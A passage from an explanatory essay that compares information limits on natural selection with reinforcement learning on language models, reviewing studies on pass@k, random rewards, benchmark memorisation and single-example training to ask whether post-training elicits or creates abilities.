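Worden applies his limit to the human brain, which he expects to have gained less than one bit per generation because it shares the total with the immune system, the muscles and everything else. Two million years is about 100,000 generations of 20 years, so the brain would have gained less than 100,000 bits of design information, or about 12 kilobytes. He concludes that this must be very small compared with the design already present in the mammalian brain. People who think post-training adds little make nearly the same argument about the base model. But the human case shows how much a small addition can change,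 since language appeared in the human lineage.

Worden also allows for a case that resembles elicitation. If a single gene had switched off eye development in moles but their DNA still contained the instructions for building eyes, descendants that moved back into the light could regain eyes within a few generations, far faster than his limit permits. The limit therefore applies only to long-term averages and to new designs, because recovering an old design can take very little selection.

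### The dispute over the limit

The physicist David MacKay reached a different figure in a 1999 paper and again in his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model, a genome is a row of G positions, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one good position per generation. With sexual reproduction, which mixes the genomes of two parents, it gains on the order of √G. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is up to roughly 10,000.

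Worden objects that MacKay never defined information properly, and a calculation partly supports him. In a random population, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000, and the fitter half averages about 4,000 more good positions than the whole population. But selecting that half raises each position's chance of being good only from 50% to 50.004%. This first gain totals less than half a bit by Shannon's measure.

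The small shifts add up, though, and the information grows with the square of the total shift. If 100 generations gain 300,000 good positions altogether, each position is good 50.3% of the time. That amounts to about 2,600 bits across the genome, whereas a limit of one bit per generation would allow at most 100. So MacKay's population exceeds the limit even when the information is counted properly, if his assumption about fitness holds.

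Worden also objects to that assumption. He argues that fitness is closer to a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, and a complex organ needs many parts to fit together. The ten-step example involved the same difference. In MacKay's model, each good position adds to an organism's fitness, as when a scorer checks each step of a model's work, while Worden's enzymes add to fitness only when the whole chain works. Which of them is right depends on the trait. Many traits do depend on many genes with small effects, as MacKay's model requires, but the first appearance of a working protein probably doesn't.

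Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that explains much of the gap. They measure the cost of selection in one generation as

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genome g, and w_g is the number of offspring such an individual leaves compared with the average. If a fraction p of the population leaves all the offspring, w_g is 1/p for those individuals and zero for the rest, and C is log₂(1/p) once more. The information gained in a generation is at most kNC, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

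The factor N arises because selection chooses a parent separately for every individual in the next generation. Similarly, the log₂(1/p) bits in the first example were for one problem, and a training run on 10,000 problems can gain up to that much on each.

Selection comes close to this bound only when it is weak. If only carriers of a useful gene can reproduce, the gene takes over in one generation, but the gain is just one bit per unit of cost. A slight advantage gains up to N bits per unit of cost, because it only has to bias changes that would have happened by chance anyway. Hledík and colleagues explain that earlier limits were much stricter because Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models. With a population of 10,000, two selected parents and a cost of 0.03 bits, the new bound allows 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations.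 Hledík's team doubts that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains.

They also point out a trade-off known to plant and animal breeders. Beyond a certain strength, harder selection speeds up the immediate response but reduces the long-run response, because the population loses variation that later generations would have used. The model that replaced its general method with a shortcut lost variation in the same way.

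### Where the comparison breaks down

The limits on natural selection don't apply to language models, because a model can make a thousand attempts at a problem and learn from the two that pass, while a mammal can't have a thousand young and lose 998. The computing budget limits the number of attempts, and developers can raise that budget.

Biological selection also works on random mutations, most of which do nothing or cause harm. A model's attempts come from a distribution that pretraining shaped on human writing, so even its failures usually look like reasonable steps towards a solution. A pass rate of one in ten on a single step is therefore a realistic starting figure for a language model, but far too high for a random change to a protein.

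Selection alone can only make existing genomes more common, and new ones have to come from mutation or from mixing two parents' genomes. The largest difference in training a model is that the gradient update from one success changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. If a model learns on one problem to check its arithmetic, it may also do so on thousands of problems that weren't in the batch. Training on short problems can therefore raise the pass rate on a long one before the model has ever solved it. Updates from many problems also add up in a single set of weights. This partly does what sexual reproduction does in MacKay's model, which is to combine useful changes from different individuals.

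The same sharing has a drawback. A species spreads its variation over many individuals, so a trait that dies out in one valley may survive in the next. A training run normally has one current set of weights, so a method that the model stops using disappears from all later attempts. Unlike evolution, developers can keep the earlier weights and start again from them.

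## Experiments that test whether the rewarded skill was already there

Researchers can compare a base model and its tuned version on the same problems. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already had, the base model should solve the problems the tuned model solves, given enough attempts. If training builds new abilities, the tuned model should solve some problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts.

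### A thousand attempts at each problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On each maths problem they drew between 128 and 1,024 answers from the base model, and as many from the tuned one. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the pass rate on a problem is p, the chance of that is

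1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With 1,024 attempts, a problem that the model solves one time in 100 almost certainly counts as solved. The probability is 64% for a problem it solves one time in 1,000, and about 10% for one it solves one time in 10,000. By the formula in the previous section, selecting a one-in-1,024 success moves a model by 10 bits, so the test measures whether training moved the model more than about 10 bits from its base on any problem.

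The tuned models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its tuned version. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

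They also followed one training run closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
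| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the new problems almost tripled, but the model could solve about 43 fewer of them in 256 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

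The test can detect an increase. DeepSeek had also fine-tuned a Qwen model of this size on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and that model beat its base at every k. Both sides of the dispute would expect this result, because imitating a stronger model provides outside information on every token.

Yue and colleagues conclude that every line of reasoning the tuned model uses was already present in the base model. Their direct evidence for this is thinner than their evidence on solved problems. They calculated how probable the tuned model's answers to two AIME problems were under the base model, averaged over tokens. The answers were about as probable as the base model's own most typical ones. But a few decisive steps can be very improbable without changing the average much. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer each had a probability of one in 1,000, they would add about 100 bits to the answer's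 total surprisal, enough to make the base model extremely unlikely to produce it, but would raise the average by only 0.1 bits per token.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the model's internal states. It reports that reinforcement learning changes the final output probabilities but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Lucky guesses and lost variety

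Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 might reflect luck more than skill. Yue and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including by reading every correct answer each model gave to the hardest school-maths problems it had solved, those with a pass rate below 5%. The base model had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the tuned model for 4 of 6.

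They also removed the 12 AIME problems, out of 30, that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves kept their shape. The base models caught up in programming too, where an attempt must pass every unit test and guessing almost never works. The hand checks cover only a few dozen problems, but together with the programming results they make it unlikely that guessing explains the pattern.

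A better objection is that pass@k at large k depends on variety. Suppose a tuned model always answers 60% of the problems correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest. Its score stays at 60% even with a thousand attempts per problem, while a less accurate model that varies its answers keeps solving more problems. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the tuned model's sampling more random until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its scores rose slightly at large k but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

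*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in the total number of solved problems can conceal real gains. It tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solved. This is weak evidence by itself, because a problem with a 0.3% pass rate has about a 54% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. Some problems would therefore enter and leave the solved list even if researchers tested the same weights twice.

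Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. They sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained on one group at a time. Training only on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of their benchmarks, while groups with more successes could produce progressively larger declines. Some problems in the no-success group must have yielded a success during training, since eight failures leave the weights unchanged. So the decline that Yue and colleagues measured may come largely from continued training on problems the model could already solve. The shortcut example in the previous section showed how this can happen.

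### Rewards that carry no information

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Rulin Shao and colleagues were the first to show, in 2025, that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong. Random rewards are independent of the answer key, so they carry zero bits about which answers are correct. Any gain from training on them must come from the starting model, the text of the problems and the training algorithm. This result fits easily with the view that post-training mostly elicits existing abilities. If rewards worked by teaching the model mathematics, random rewards should have produced no gain.

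Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Random rewards clearly raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and so did rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. The same rewards had little effect on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, or made it worse.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. To check, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

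| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were new, Qwen's accuracy was 2%. These figures are hard to explain except by memorisation.

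The audit is also relevant to the 13-number update from earlier sections, since that work used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several of the same tests. The update recovered about three quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, where Wu and colleagues found memorisation in the corresponding base model. It recovered 11% on Minerva, where they found almost none. The 13-number update did best where the model was most likely to have seen the problems, but four tests are too few to be conclusive, and a 196-number update recovered most of the gain on Minerva too.

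Random rewards could bring out memorised answers through clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one round of updates moves a token's probability. Wu and colleagues use a band of 20% either side of the token's old probability. Inside the band, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, and the pushes cancel. Outside it, only pushes back towards the band remain. A token that started at 50% has a band from 40% to 60% and stays near the middle. A token that started at 85% has a band from 68% to 102%, so training can push it back up from below the band but never down from above it. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to write whatever it was already likely to write, and if that is a memorised solution, its score rises.

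*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also traces the effect to clipping, and argues that under random rewards the updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. Its researchers believe their training problems were not contaminated, because none of their datasets is among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is compatible with the audit, which concerns test problems. The list is also little evidence about whether Qwen2.5-Math was trained on copies of the problems from ordinary web pages.

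Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found that putting each question in Qwen's official chat format, which the base model had never seen in pretraining, sharply lowered its score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance the model already had without that format. Shao and colleagues had proposed that training brings out a habit Qwen already has, such as writing its reasoning as code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues for memorisation from the model's internal layers, but it counts every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked. That would include questions the model got right only because it had learned the format.

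To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and trained on 700 problems of either 5 or 10 steps. The answers ran to many decimal places, so a model would almost never have passed under pass-or-fail rewards. Wu and colleagues instead gave a score between 0 and 1 for how close the answer was. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step problems. Inverted rewards, equal to 1 minus the correct score, quickly destroyed performance.

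The inverted rewards carry exactly as much information as the correct ones, since anyone who knows the rule can recover one from the other. Random rewards carry no information but did far less harm than the inverted ones.

With correct rewards, Qwen's average answer became better than the best of 16 answers from the starting model. This is evidence of learning beyond format and memory, although picking the best of 16 provides only about 4 bits of selection, far less than picking the best of a thousand. The Llama model never passed this mark. Wu and colleagues also conclude that memorisation, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because long arithmetic and competition maths differ in more than whether the model has seen them. Scoring the randomly rewarded model on competition problems published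 after Qwen's release would be a cleaner test.

### One problem and two million attempts

If training mostly elicits an ability the model already has, the number of different training problems shouldn't matter much, because each one only gives the model a chance to practise. A model that has to learn the mathematics from training should learn very little of it from one problem.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math, a 1.5-billion-weight model, on a single problem. At each step they sampled 8 answers to each of 128 copies of the problem, which made 1,024 attempts per step and about two million over a run of 2,000 steps. In one set of runs, the problem was about the pressure of wind on a sail, and the accepted answer was 12.8 miles per hour.

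The rewards of such a run could carry two million bits, at one bit per attempt, but the accepted answer was the only information the scorer used that the model lacked. The model gave that answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts before training, so the label supplied about 4 bits, measured by the model's own probabilities. (The exact answer rounds to 12.7, which the model gave 58% of the time.) The researchers' choice of problem from a pool of 1,209 adds at most about 10 bits.

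The table compares the best single problem, a geometry question, with other treatments of the same model. The average covers six maths tests.

| Treatment | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem as a worked example in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Training for varied output, no reward, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Reward for giving any readable final answer, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
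| Reward for correct answers, one problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Reward for correct answers, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem worked as well as training on 1,209, as the elicitation view predicts. A reward for producing a final answer that the scorer could read, whether or not the answer was right, produced about 60% of the average gain. On MATH500, the untrained model put a final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. But training did more than put boxes around answers that were already in the responses. When Wang and colleagues had another model judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, it found the right answer in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, almost the same as the automatic score.

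The small-update experiments needed to be checked against prompting, and the effect of prompting depended on the size of the model. Putting a single worked example in the prompt gave the 1.5-billion-weight model less than half the gain it got from reinforcement learning on the same problem. For the 7-billion-weight version, the example raised the average score from 22.4 to 37.4, compared with 40.2 for reinforcement learning. The prompt therefore produced 84% of the larger model's gain without changing its weights.

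Whether the label was correct still mattered. Wang and colleagues reran training on the sail problem with different labels. The best MATH500 score was 74.8% with the label 12.8 and 73.4% with the more accurate 12.7. An enormous wrong number, which the model never produced and so was never rewarded for, gave 64.4%, about the same as training without rewards. The wrong label "4", which the model could learn to give, did worse, at 57.0%.

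The text the model practised on also mattered. When Wang and colleagues cut the problem down to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, the average fell from 35.0 to 30.0, although the answer was the same. Only the full problem required the model to set up a formula, find a constant and substitute values on every attempt. This fits the Go section's account of a system that learns mainly from its own work.

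The model got its single training problem right almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. They rose by 3.4 points on average between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues explain that a term in the training objective rewards varied output, so the model still makes occasional mistakes, which keep the updates from falling to zero. Late in training, its answers to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

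Other models gained less from the same method. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at almost the same average, 17.5, and reached only 19.0 with one problem and 21.0 with two. Training on all 1,209 problems got it to 19.8. It had already been instruction-tuned and seldom fell into repetition, so it had less to gain from learning to finish its answers. On a Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, one problem added 6.9 points, sixteen added 10.5, and the full set added more. More problems may therefore help mainly after elicitation has produced its easy gains.

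The contamination reported in *Reasoning or Memorization?* affects these results too, because MATH500 is one of the contaminated tests. Minerva showed almost no sign of contamination, and training on the sail problem raised the smaller model's score on it from 8.1% to 29.8%, so memorised answers can't explain the entire gain. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology, much as the maths update of Zhu and colleagues improved answers on general knowledge.

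### Longer runs and larger models

The run that Yue and colleagues tracked closely lasted 450 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. They leave open whether the tuned model would overtake its base at large k with more training. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of 8, helped slightly.

Yue and colleagues took most of their maths models from a project called SimpleRL-Zoo, which also reported a result that conflicts with theirs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that a tuned Mistral model with 24 billion weights stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base on two competition tests as k rose to 128. Choosing among 128 samples is only 7 bits of selection, and the base model might have caught up by k = 1,024. But most of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested had closed the gap by k = 128, so the pattern they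 found isn't universal.

In the largest published test, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion weights, without supervised fine-tuning first. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing throughout. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. If they are right, the account given by Yue and colleagues is correct for the second phase but leaves out the first.

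The early rise is evidence against the strict claim that a tuned model never solves anything its base couldn't solve in a thousand attempts. But the rise may partly reflect longer answers, since the base model rarely wrote out its reasoning and the developers raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. Tang and colleagues describe the new patterns as dormant since pretraining, which sounds more like elicitation. They also say that reinforcement learning can't invent concepts missing from the pretraining data, although they didn't test this by withholding a concept.

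Their comparison of model sizes also suggests that the base model is the main source of the gains. Under the same training set-up, the trillion-weight model reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps of feedback, while a 104-billion-weight model reached 71.7% even after 5,200.

Other work explains when the base model should limit what training can add. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal result that no algorithm of this family can progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It also cites the opposing claim that reinforcement learning finds new solutions when tasks are unfamiliar and training is long enough. The two are compatible if training starts on easier problems, as the previous section described. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports experiments where training on solvable steps builds complex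 solutions that were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes staged problems for the same purpose.

Except for Ring-Zero, nearly all this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, trained briefly and mostly on maths with a single final answer. Large runs at the leading laboratories train agents that use tools over many steps. Yue and colleagues name this kind of interaction as one way future training might produce new abilities. Outsiders cannot repeat the thousand-sample test on a laboratory's models if it keeps the base models private.
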